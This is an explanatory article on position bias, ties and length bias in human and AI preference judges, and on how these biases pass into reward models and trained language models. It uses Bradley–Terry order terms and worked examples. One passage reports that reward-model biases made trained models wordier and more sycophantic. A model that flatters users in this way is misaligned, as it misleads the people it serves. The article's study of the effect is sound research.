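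The researchers also tested this on 1,000 artificial comparisons, a fifth of them designed as ties. When the simulated judges could report a tie, the method estimated the share of ties correctly. When a random choice between A and B replaced each tie, the estimate stayed about ten percentage points too low, no matter how many comparisons were used.

Asking the same people twice can help estimate how many have no preference. Suppose 100 people make the same forced choice twice and 30 of them switch. If people with no preference choose at random each time, about half of them will switch, so there are probably about 60 such people. According to another Quirk's article, some people may deliberately switch so that they choose each product once. In that case, more than half of those with no preference would switch, and their true number would be lower than 60. The method also assumes that everyone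 else has a stable preference, but people whose tastes change between the two tastings would switch too.

The same uncertainty affects AI preference data. In HelpSteer2-Preference, labellers may have found some of the pairs that averaged out to no preference equally good and disagreed about others. Scale AI's live site has separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons, which will collect more ties than a single button would if its users behave like the participants in Jeon's chip study. Some developers instead count contradictory verdicts in a swap test as ties, but position bias can also cause the contradictions.

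### Do AI labels record real preferences?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many human labels used to train AI models do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. When researchers asked the same people again months later, the answers on some issues seemed almost random.

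Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which are opinions people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.

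The 57% is a share of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all labels. The classification is also partly circular, because Ghafouri and colleagues define a non-attitude as a response to content that gives no plausible reason for a preference. It is therefore unsurprising that they put all the inconsistent scores for generic content in that category. A person's score for a greeting may also have depended on the other replies they had just seen, in which case the inconsistency would be a carryover or contrast effect.

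A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One labeller gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request with different technical wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When they removed the highly inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency pushes the results towards more permissive judgments, rather than just adding random noise.

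However, the scale could produce part of this pattern. A labeller who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can never be inconsistent by 15 points, while one who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. If most of the prompts are fairly harmful, strict labellers will look more consistent even if their opinions are no more stable. Removing labellers at random would also change some close majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether filtering produces better reward models.

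A defender of current practice could argue that inconsistency is normal. In Thurstone's model, people contradict themselves when two options are close, and someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a weak preference that an AI model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but not for people who have no preference or whose answers depend on wording or order. When answers depend on wording or order, adding more labels makes the AI model better at learning the effect of the presentation.

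Consistency checks cannot find every problem either. One labeller may always interpret "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both could give stable answers regardless of order or wording while answering different questions. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the labellers how they understand the word, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

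## How can position bias be estimated and removed from the data?

Researchers can estimate position bias by showing a judge at least some pairs of answers in both orders. A Bradley–Terry model with an order term then removes the bias from the scores. This approach does not correct for a judge's preference for long or well-formatted answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the simpler and more common method of recording a tie whenever the verdict differs between the two orders. The result then depends on how the developer handles the ties.

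### Four treatments of the same verdicts

In the earlier example, X beats Y 75% of the time when X comes first and 45% when it comes second. Suppose a judge with these probabilities sees the pair once in each order, and the two verdicts are independent.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| X | X | 0.75 × 0.45 = 33.75% |
| Y | Y | 0.25 × 0.55 = 13.75% |
| X | Y | 0.75 × 0.55 = 41.25% |
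| Y | X | 0.25 × 0.45 = 11.25% |

In the last two rows the judge contradicts itself, choosing the first slot twice or the second slot twice. Four ways of handling these contradictions give three different results.

| Treatment | X's share |
|---|---|
| Average all the verdicts | 60% |
| Count each contradiction as half a win for each answer | 60% |
| Keep only the consistent pairs | 71% |
| Fit a Bradley–Terry model with an order term | 61% |

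The first two treatments always give the same result, because each answer wins once in a contradictory pair. Keeping only the consistent pairs gives 33.75 ÷ (33.75 + 13.75), or 71%.

The order term $b$ raises the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. If $d$ is the difference between X's score and Y's, the two orders give

$$d+b=\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}=1.10\qquad\qquad d-b=\ln\frac{0.45}{0.55}=-0.20$$

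Adding the two equations and halving the result gives a score difference of 0.45, which means X would win 61% of the time if position gave neither answer an advantage. Subtracting the equations and halving the result gives an order term of 0.65.

The 60% describes how this judge behaves in a balanced test, and the 61% estimates how it would behave without position bias. The 71% describes neither. To see where it comes from, compare the odds that a consistent pair goes to X:

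$$\frac{P(\text{X wins twice})}{P(\text{Y wins twice})}=e^{d+b}\cdot e^{d-b}=e^{2d}$$

Filtering removes the position bias because the order term cancels. But it also exaggerates the preference, doubling the log-odds from 0.45 to 0.90, because X has to win twice to stay in the data as a winner.

The doubling depends on the two verdicts being independent. In the other version of the worked example, the judge always gave the same verdict when it saw a pair in the same order. X won in both orders for 45 of the 100 pairs, and Y did for 25. Filtering then leaves 70 pairs, of which X won 45, or 64%. The other three treatments give the same results as before, because they use only the win rates in each order.

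The choice of treatment for position bias can reverse the result of a real comparison. In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing which customer reviews an AI system reads before it summarises them. Five AI judges compared the resulting summaries with those from a standard method on 156 questions, with controls for position, and decided by majority.

| Method | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons | Share of all comparisons | Ties as half-wins |
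|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ Minimizer | 51 | 8 | 97 | 86% | 33% | 64% |
| WassRank OT | 66 | 28 | 62 | 70% | 42% | 62% |

W₁ Minimizer looks far better when ties are excluded, while WassRank OT looks better when only outright wins count. The two are almost level when ties count as half-wins. Thakur and colleagues report the first two measures, and their abstract includes the 86% figure.

Counting a tie as half a win for each option works well when the ties are real. Cattelan analysed the Viennese students' choices of university first by splitting each "no preference" answer evenly, then with a model in which people report no preference when the difference they feel is below a threshold. London's score moved only from 0.982 to 0.998, and Paris's from 0.561 to 0.566. But contradictory answers in a swap test are not always real ties.

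### From home advantage to AI judges

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a strength. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver extended it by multiplying the strength of the first item by a constant. Sports statisticians model home advantage the same way. In the example, the constant is $e^{0.65}$, or about 1.9, so coming first nearly doubles an answer's odds of winning.

The model is easy to fit. *Tasteless thickening agents?*, a German taste test, uses a standard logistic regression with one coefficient for each product, and an order term adds only one more coefficient. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes a free software package with a built-in option for the order term.

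*DIAL*, from September 2026, gives every AI judge its own order term. For judge $k$ comparing answers from models $i$ and $j$, the log-odds of choosing $i$ are

$$u_{ki}-u_{kj}+a\,b_k$$

where $a$ is 1 if $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive $b_k$ means that the judge favours the first answer. The researchers collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, who compared answers from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and a third benchmark, PandaLM, in both orders. The estimated order terms varied widely in size and direction, and judges with larger ones generally had higher flip rates.

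The paper does not simply average the two orders, because averaging moves every preference towards 50%. With an order term of 0.65, averaging only lowers a preference of 61% to 60%, but the shift grows quickly with the bias. *BayesJudge* estimates that Claude Haiku 4.5 has a 99% chance of choosing the second of two equally good summaries, which corresponds to an order term of about 4.6 in favour of the second slot. If the better of two summaries would win 88% of the time without position bias, then with this judge it wins nearly always in the favoured slot and about 7% of the time in the other, for an average of only 53%. Keeping only the consistent pairs overstates the preference, giving 98%, and discards 93% of the pairs.

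Under the model, averaging over the two orders never changes which of two answers comes out ahead, but it does change the sizes of the preferences. A Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the averaged preferences exactly, because it requires score differences to add up. Suppose A's score is 1 above B's, B's is 1 above C's, and the order term is 2. After averaging, A beats B 61% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.45, and B beats C by the same margin. If these differences added up, A would beat C by 0.90, or 71% of the time, but A's average against C is 74%. *DIAL* proves that this mismatch arises for almost any set of scores when a judge has position bias and at least three items have all been compared with one another.

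The mismatch is often small, as it is here. When the scores are close together, averaging shrinks all the differences by nearly the same proportion, so a ranking from balanced data can still be right. The shrinkage matters more when measuring the strength of a preference or combining judges with different biases. A strongly biased judge's averaged preferences would look weak even if the judge could tell good answers from bad ones.

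### How many pairs need swapping?

In principle, showing one pair in both orders is enough to separate the order term from the scores if the comparisons link all the items. In practice, estimating the order term takes many verdicts, but not every pair has to be judged in both orders.

*DIAL* proves that the order term can sometimes be recovered even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C, and the log-odds for the first item in each pair are 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4. Without position bias, the first two would add up to the third. Their sum is 1.8, which exceeds the third by 0.4. This excess must be the order term, because the sum contains it twice and the third contains it once. Subtracting 0.4 from each of the log-odds gives score differences of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.

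The order term can be estimated if some loop of comparisons, followed back to its starting item, has a total other than zero. Each step from the item in the first slot to the item in the second adds 1 to the total, and each step in the other direction subtracts 1. The shortest such loop is a pair shown in both orders, which has a total of 2.

The rule fails for a common design in which a developer compares a new model with several older ones and always shows the new model's answer first. If the older models are never compared with one another, there is no loop with a non-zero total, and any advantage from position looks exactly like quality. Showing the new model's answer second in a few of the pairs solves the problem. It is also safer than relying on triangles such as A, B and C, because anything else that keeps the differences from adding up would look like position bias.

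The researchers tested how few swaps are enough. They took the five judges with the highest flip rates on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept all their judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the opposite order. They then checked how well the resulting scores predicted held-out human preferences. A Bradley–Terry fit that ignored both order and judge identity became markedly worse on these unbalanced data, while the fits with order terms stayed stable on all three benchmarks.

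In a harsher version of the test, the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content. This further worsened the simple fit and also harmed a version of *DIAL* that kept the judges separate but had no order terms. The full version again performed well. All these methods used some human labels to adjust the scores, so the test does not show that order terms alone make AI judges agree with people.

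The model also assumes that a judge has the same position bias on every pair. This may not hold, since some judges in the experiments on answer order favour different slots on different tasks. *DIAL* tests the assumption in a simulation with 10 items, four judges and 20,000 AI judgments. The typical error in the estimated order terms rose from 0.04 when the bias was constant to 0.11 when it varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 1. With varying bias, the estimates reflected each judge's average bias. The rankings also became less accurate, but they remained better than those from the method without order terms. The simulated variation was unrelated to which item was better. A single order term, like a balanced design, cannot remove a position bias that helps some kinds of answer more than others.

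### What the contradictions reveal

*BayesJudge* estimates the same bias with slightly different notation. Each comparison has a preference $\theta$ and a tendency towards ties $\tau$, while the judge has a position bias $\beta$ that it brings to every pair. If $\ell_{AB}$ and $\ell_{BA}$ are the log-odds that the judge chooses A over B in the two orders, then

$$\ell_{AB}=2\theta+2\beta\qquad\qquad \ell_{BA}=2\theta-2\beta$$

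$$\theta=\frac{\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BA}}{4}\qquad\qquad \beta=\frac{\ell_{AB}-\ell_{BA}}{4}$$

The tendency towards ties cancels out. In the worked example, the log-odds of 1.10 and −0.20 give a $\theta$ of 0.22 and a $\beta$ of 0.32. Both are half the earlier values because *BayesJudge* gives A the score $\theta$ and B the score $-\theta$, a difference of $2\theta$. Anyone comparing bias estimates from *BayesJudge* and *DIAL* has to double those from *BayesJudge*.

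If the judge sees the answers in only one order, position bias and the difference in quality can't be estimated separately. For example, if the judge always saw answer X first and chose it 75% of the time, X may be much better and the judge unbiased, or the two answers may be equally good and the judge strongly biased toward the first one.

An AI judge usually returns a verdict rather than a probability, so the formula does not work on a single pair. The method combines evidence from many pairs, updating its estimate of the judge's bias after each one. The researchers tested it on 1,000 simulated comparisons with two judges, and it estimated a bias of 0.01 for the unbiased judge and 1.40 for the one that favoured the first slot. When they used only one order, the estimate for the biased judge remained clearly wrong. The labels in a separate test set were also about 1.7 times as probable,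 on average, when position bias was estimated as when it was assumed to be absent.

Two counts are enough to estimate the order term, $b$. Under either model, the number of pairs on which the judge chose the first slot twice, divided by the number on which it chose the second slot twice, should be about $e^{2b}$. The quality of the answers cancels out of this ratio, just as position cancels out of the consistent pairs. In the example, the ratio is 41.25 ÷ 11.25, or 3.67, and half its natural logarithm is 0.65, the order term. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini chose the second slot twice for 273 pairs and the first slot twice for 27. These counts give a 76% lean towards the second slot, the same as *BayesJudge*'s full model.

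A developer who deletes pairs whose verdicts contradict each other when the order is swapped also deletes the direct evidence of position bias. Keeping both verdicts takes no extra work and lets anyone repeat the analysis with a different treatment of those pairs.

### When the flip rate exceeds 50%

A very high flip rate is itself evidence of position bias. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, consider a judge that prefers one answer but makes random errors. If it chooses the preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, regardless of order, its flip rate is

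$$2p(1-p)$$

This is highest when $p$ is 0.5, at 50%, and mixing easy and hard pairs cannot raise it further. A rate reliably above 50% therefore means the judge is responding to order.

A judge that ignores the answers and chooses the first slot with probability $q$ has a flip rate of

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

This is never below 50%.

Four families of open-weight models compared answers from the same four families. They gave 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. The judge's choice changed when the order was reversed for 55.4% of the pairs, and the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

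| Judge family | Flip rate | Chance of choosing the first slot if the judge ignored the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% | 88% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% | — |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% | — |

Gemma's result is decisive evidence of position bias. If its choices depended partly on the answers, it would have to choose the first slot even more than 88% of the time on equally good answers to produce so many flips. Yi's result is less certain, because with 1,164 pairs its flip rate is only a little over two standard errors above 50%. The results for Llama and Qwen could come from random errors, a moderate position bias or both. A judge with a flip rate below 50% can still have a position bias. In the version of the worked example where the judge never varies, the flip rate is only 30%, but order causes every flip.

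Awuni and colleagues mainly tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. They counted each contradiction as half a win and found that answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges of the same family. When they kept only the consistent pairs, the figure rose to 21.1 points.

They do not regard the larger number as a correction. Some of the rise is arithmetic, because contradictory pairs contribute no preference in either direction. Removing them would raise 6.7 points to about 15 if the remaining 44.6% of pairs were typical. The rest of the rise suggests that the remaining pairs weren't typical. Qwen supplied many more of them than Gemma did, so the filter changed which judges had the most influence as well as which answers they were comparing.

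The filter also favours easy pairs when there is only one judge. With an order term of 0.65, a judge gives consistent verdicts on 45% of pairs with equally good answers, but 76% of pairs with a score difference of 2. The filtered data therefore contain too few close comparisons, and those that remain look more decisive than they were.

Position bias can also be mistaken for extreme favouritism towards certain models. Gemma's verdicts differed from those of a balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, but most of the disagreement probably comes from its tendency to choose the first slot, which produces contradictory verdicts that are counted as ties.

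### Why length is harder to remove than position

It would be natural to add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model, next to the one for position. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone can never determine its value. (This is not the team that tested the order of rubric options.)

In their model, answer $i$ has quality $\theta_i$ and a feature $x_i$, which is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The judge's taste for length is $c$, and $\kappa$ is the order term. When answer $a$ comes before answer $b$, the log-odds that it wins are

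$$\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa$$

Adding any number $\delta$ to the quality of every long answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves the probability of every comparison unchanged. If long answers beat short ones with log-odds of 1, for example, the verdicts fit three explanations equally well: long answers are better by 1 and the judge has no bias toward length, long and short answers are equally good and the judge's bias is 1, or long answers are worse by 0.5 and the bias is 1.5.

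Position doesn't have this problem because the same answer can appear in both slots. But each answer has only one length, so the data contain no comparison in which its length changes and its quality stays the same.

The researchers tested this with four AI judges and 48 sets of answers. For each possible value of $c$, they found the quality scores that best fitted the verdicts and measured the model's overall fit. The fit was exactly the same for every value of $c$, even when they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, to 6,320 in the largest sets.

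Software will still produce an estimate, because statisticians commonly include prior assumptions that keep the scores from becoming too large. Xu and colleagues show that these assumptions alone determine how the result is divided between quality and bias. Using them amounts to assuming that good answers are no longer than bad ones and counting any tendency of long answers to win as bias.

This helps only if the assumption is true. In one experiment, the researchers made it true by building answers to factual questions from true and false statements and adding empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to some of them. They measured how many of the five best answers out of 30 each judge's ranking recovered. In two other datasets, answers that people or GPT-4 rated highly tended to be longer.

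| Material | Best answers found without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed answers, Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50% | 82% |
| Constructed answers, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 56% | 76% |
| SummEval, summaries rated by people | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, answers ranked by GPT-4 | 58% | 52% |

In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between length and quality passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. Stronger judges had little to gain from the correction. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five of the best constructed answers without it, although the researchers tested Opus on only one set.

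Opus's results also show how well balancing the order can protect a ranking. Its order term was 1.36, so it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time, but its ranking was still perfect because every pair appeared in both orders. Swapping the order did not correct for length, however. Among the five judges that clearly preferred elaborate answers, a majority vote over both orders recovered 61% of the best answers, the same share as before.

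### Two ways to separate quality from style

One solution is to show the judge the same content in two versions, one brief and one elaborate. If both have the same quality $\theta$, it cancels in the comparison, leaving only the judge's preference for elaboration and its position bias. Swapping the order of the versions separates these two effects.

The researchers analysed the same verdicts with and without the information that pairs of versions shared their content. The verdicts gave no evidence about $c$ without this information, but with it even the smallest sets, which had eight pieces of content, gave a clear estimate. Moving $c$ by 1 from the best estimate could make the observed verdicts about 49,000 times less probable, and the evidence grew steadily in larger sets.

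The design instead assumes that the two versions are equally good. This is reasonable when they differ only by empty phrases, but an elaboration that explains a difficult step may improve an answer, and the method would count that improvement as bias. The emotional rewrites in Lukassen's experiment raise the same problem.

The other solution is to collect some trusted labels, for example from careful human judges. Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting to GPT-4o-mini's judgments on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes bad answers with superficial appeal. Agreement with the human labels rose from 58% to 86% on one group of these misleading pairs and from 63% to 80% on another. On ordinary pairs it fell slightly, from 94% to 93%.

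Trusted labels can also help a developer decide whether to use a correction. Xu and colleagues propose applying it only if the corrected scores agree with a small trusted sample at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. They tested this rule 6,000 times for each sample size. It allowed a harmful correction twice with five labels and never with ten or more. However, the tests covered only 60 sets of answers, so the rule could still fail on as many as 6% of sets.

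The rule often rejects corrections that would help. It accepted them 22% of the time with five labels and 59% with 40. It also depends on the trusted judges' labels not sharing the bias being corrected. If those judges also like empty elaboration, the rule will count that preference as evidence of quality.

### Training the judge to ignore order

Developers can train the judge to be more consistent instead of correcting its verdicts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes 2025 work by Whitehouse and colleagues that rewards a judge for correct verdicts and for choosing the same answer in both orders. *FairJudge* (2026) also rewards consistency in the last stage of training, and extends the idea to different ways of asking for a judgment. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also aims to reduce bias through training.

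The reward for correctness is essential because a reward for consistency alone could replace position bias with a bias that swap tests cannot detect, such as a preference for longer answers. Correctness is easy to reward in mathematics, where the right answer is known, but harder to reward in advice or creative writing, where the training labels may contain presentation effects.

Training for other purposes can also worsen position bias, as may have happened with the typed decision models Perplexity Decider and Clef. A developer who retrains a judge therefore has to repeat the swap test on the new version, using close pairs from the task it will judge.

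## What do presentation effects do to models trained on the labels?

Position bias mostly weakens what a model learns from labels if the labellers saw each pair in random order. But if one kind of answer usually came first, the model can learn to favour that kind. Models also learn a labeller's preference for long answers, whatever the order, and in experiments training has greatly amplified such preferences. The claims about order rest mainly on arithmetic, because no published study seems to have trained otherwise identical models on labels from fixed and balanced orders.

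### Random order weakens preferences

In the worked example, X leads Y by 0.45 in log-odds and the judge has an order term of 0.65. With random order, X wins 60% of the labels, so a reward model fitted to them learns a gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. If the order term were 2, X would win 92% of the time when first and 18% when second. It would then win 55% of the labels overall, and the learned gap would shrink to 0.19.

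Collecting more labels makes the 0.19 estimate more precise but does not bring it back to 0.45. Detecting that X is ahead at all also takes about 23% more labels with an order term of 0.65, and more than five times as many with an order term of 2.

Random labelling errors also shrink preferences. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates imperfect AI labels by reversing 5%, 10% or 20% of the true preferences at random. For X and Y, an order term of 0.65 shrinks the preference as much as reversing about 5% of the labels. How much an order term of 2 shrinks a preference depends on how close the pair is.

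| True gap | Learned gap | Share of the gap that survives | Equivalent share of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.19 | 43% | 28% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 53% | 18% |
| 4 | 2.74 | 68% | 4% |

The gap shrinks proportionally most in close pairs, so the reward model understates subtle differences more than obvious ones. The shrinkage can also vary by subject. If a judge has an order term of 2 on essays and none on code, a small improvement to an essay receives less than half the reward of an equal improvement to a program.

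### Unbalanced order misdirects training

Now suppose X comes first in 90% of the comparisons. With the original order term of 0.65, X wins

$$0.9\times75\%+0.1\times45\%=72\%$$

of the labels, which gives a learned gap of 0.94, more than twice the true one. If Y comes first 90% of the time, X wins only 48%, and the reward model learns that Y is slightly better.

A bias toward one slot misleads the reward model only if the slot is correlated with something in the text. If a developer samples both answers from one model with the same settings and shows them in the order they were generated, neither slot gets a particular kind of answer, so this fixed order works as well as shuffling. But if a new model's answers usually come first and contain more bullet points, the reward model can attribute the first slot's advantage to the bullet points. Sorting answers by length or by an earlier score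 creates the same problem. HelpSteer2-Preference may have had such a correlation, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

### How a small gap becomes a large shift

Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, with a strength called $\beta$. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the formula for the ideal end point of such training. It implies that a score gap between two answers changes their relative probability by

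$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)}=\frac{\pi_0(X)}{\pi_0(Y)}\times e^{(r_X-r_Y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one and $r$ the score. The last column of the next table uses a $\beta$ of 0.1, a common setting.

| Labels | Learned gap | Odds of writing X over Y multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 0.45 | 90 |
| Order term 0.65, random order | 0.41 | 60 |
| Order term 2, random order | 0.19 | 7 |
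| Order term 0.65, X first 90% of the time | 0.94 | 13,000 |
| Order term 0.65, Y first 90% of the time | −0.08 | 0.45 |

Real training stops well short of these values because data and steps are limited. Developers also adjust $\beta$ until the results look right, which can offset uniform shrinkage but not shrinkage that differs between close and clear pairs, or a gap with the wrong sign.

### Cues in the answer pass straight through

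Randomizing the order of answers does not protect against a judge's preference for a feature of the answers themselves, such as length. If a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of the longer answer, the reward model learns to add 0.5 to the longer answer's score.

To measure how biased labels affect a trained model, Ferrara and colleagues signed each answer with a first name associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated labellers then chose between answers, with an average bias of about 1.0 in log-odds towards women's names and towards Black names. A labeller with a bias of that size picks the answer with the favoured name in about 73% of equally good pairs. Before training on the labels, two models of very different sizes used each group of names about equally often. After direct preference optimisation, they gave women's names a probability of 96% to 97% and Black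 names about 99%.

The formula explains why the models overshot the labels. Training pushes a model towards whatever scores higher instead of matching the 73%, and the model can change a signature without giving up anything elsewhere in the answer.

Real labels had a less dramatic effect. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human labellers, an answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other answer won about 73% of the time. Training on these labels lengthened one model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and another's from 310 to 378. Some of the added length may be an improvement, since longer answers are sometimes better.

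Labellers liked Markdown formatting as much as length, yet training barely changed how often the models used it. The strength of a preference in the labels therefore does not reliably predict how much training will change the model's behaviour. The models had still learned some of the preference, since they predicted new labels about 7 percentage points more accurately when only one of the two answers had Markdown.

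A reward model's biases can also carry over to the language models trained with it. *BiasReducer* (2026) trained two language models with either an original reward model or an edited version of it. Training with the edited version made the language models less wordy and less sycophantic without lowering quality. Because the experiment changed the reward, this is good evidence that reward-model biases cause such behaviour.

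Ferrara and colleagues' correction adds a term for each labeller's taste to the training formula. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift in names and about half of the extra length, but it corrects only features that the developer specifies in advance. The labels alone also cannot establish how much of a taste that labellers share reflects quality, so by default the method keeps the starting model's habits. Xu and colleagues proved the same limit for AI judges. An older correction for length alone, at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens and raised the share of answers with Markdown from 58% to 70%.

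A developer who has recorded the slots could add an order term to the training formula in the same way.

### Why the usual reward model has no favourite slot

The usual reward model takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score. Its input doesn't include the position in which the labeller saw the answer, so the score can't depend on that position. The same is true of direct preference optimisation, where the language model computes the probability of each answer separately.

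Ferrara and colleagues also prove that a trained model cannot reproduce the differences between individual labellers' biases, because it isn't given the identity of the person who gave each label. In their experiments, giving each of the 60 simulated labellers a separate bias term, instead of one shared term, changed the trained model's use of names by only about one percentage point.

A judge that reads both answers together receives them in a particular order, and can learn to prefer one position. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested one such reward model, RRM-7B, on an instruction-following benchmark. The model scored 75.8 with the answers in one order and 29.6 in the other, for an average of 52.7, which is little better than guessing. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a reward model that compares videos,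 reversed its preference on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another when the order was swapped.

### A judge can learn a slot preference from balanced data

Shuffling the replies in the training data does not guarantee that an evaluator will ignore their order. Kirin shuffled them, but the evaluator still acquired a strong preference for the first reply. The table shows this preference over five passes through the data. The offset is the average amount that the order adds in favour of the first reply.

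| Passes over the data | Offset | Accuracy, one random order | Accuracy, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.53 | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| 2 | +1.26 | 57.1% | 64.7% |
| 3 | +0.83 | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| 4 | −0.04 | 65.1% | 65.3% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 65.1% | 65.3% |

The preference peaked after two passes and was gone by the fourth. Kirin originally chose the version from the second pass because it looked best on a test that always put the preferred reply first. A check on 100 swapped pairs missed the problem. It showed that scores moved in opposite directions when the replies changed places, which happens even if every score includes the same bonus for coming first.

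Something similar happened in *Writing-Zero*, a project to train a model for creative writing. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with example judgments from Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, and trained their own judge on both versions of each. Although the examples were balanced for answer order, the new judge favoured the second answer, the opposite of Claude's bias. This preference faded when they continued training with rewards for correct verdicts on balanced pairs.

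*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) attributes the position bias in these judges to the language model they are built on, which may already favour a position. Unbalanced labels did not cause the bias. To correct it, the paper puts both orders of a pair in the same training batch and penalises the judge if its preference between the two responses changes with their order.

Other designs cancel the slot by construction. The reward model in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reads both answers and returns one score $s$, and the developers use the difference between the two orders:

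$$s(X,Y)-s(Y,X)$$

Any constant bonus for the first slot appears in both terms and cancels out. The paper reports better agreement with people than when the model scores each answer separately. Kirin found a smaller gain. A small network that read both replies was right on 65.6% of pairs, compared with 64.9% for one that scored them separately, and the true difference could be close to zero.

### When a pairwise judge supplies the reward

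Some developers use a pairwise judge to reward the model during training instead of using stored labels. Jia and colleagues have the model write a group of answers, pick one at random as a reference, and compare the others with it. An answer that beats the reference gets a reward of +1, and any other gets −1.

The writing model cannot choose its slot, so it cannot learn to exploit the judge's preference for one. But that preference can outweigh the differences between answers. If the new answers always came first and the judge favoured the first slot as strongly as the Gemma 2 judges did in Awuni and colleagues' experiment, about 88% of new answers as good as the reference would beat it, giving an average reward of 0.76. Jia and colleagues discard any prompt whose average reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6, because it teaches the model little, so most prompts with equally good answers would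 be discarded. Randomising the order for each comparison, as the developers of the rubric-based reward model do, avoids this, but the preference still adds noise to the rewards.

A reward can also change when the verdict does not. Lukassen and colleagues found that in four of the tests, including the swap, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. On a plain repetition, the probability moved by only 0.003 on average. If the probability for the better answer falls from 90% to 75%, the flip rate is unaffected, but a reward based on the log-odds falls by half, from 2.2 to 1.1.

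### What dropping contradictory pairs does to the reward

Many developers ask the judge twice and delete pairs with contradictory verdicts. If the judge's errors are independent, this raises the learned gap in the worked example from 0.41 to 0.90, though the true gap is 0.45. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of writing X over Y by about 8,000 instead of 60.

Deletion also changes the mix of tasks in the data. If the earlier judge, with an order term of 2 on essays and none on code, compared pairs that all had a true gap of 0.45, 23% of the essay pairs and 52% of the code pairs would remain. A dataset that started with equal numbers of each would end up with 30% essays.

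None of this proves that filtering makes the final model worse. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs where a separate reward model scored the recorded loser higher, and models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks. That filter is meant to remove wrong labels, whereas a swap test finds pairs where the judge's choice changes when the responses switch places. Still, the result shows that cleaner labels can help a model more than losing the data hurts it.

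There is also some evidence that models turn out worse when their training labels misstate how strong preferences are. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that leaving out ties causes this distortion, and corrects for it during training. Two AI judges preferred the corrected model to a conventionally trained one in 55.8% and 53.7% of decided comparisons. The gain is small, and the distortion came from missing ties, not from presentation order.

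### How AI-labelled pipelines deal with order

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, an early large study of AI labels, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model to choose between summaries. They presented every pair in both orders to address position bias.

| Labeller | Chose the same slot twice | Slot it favoured in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
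| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

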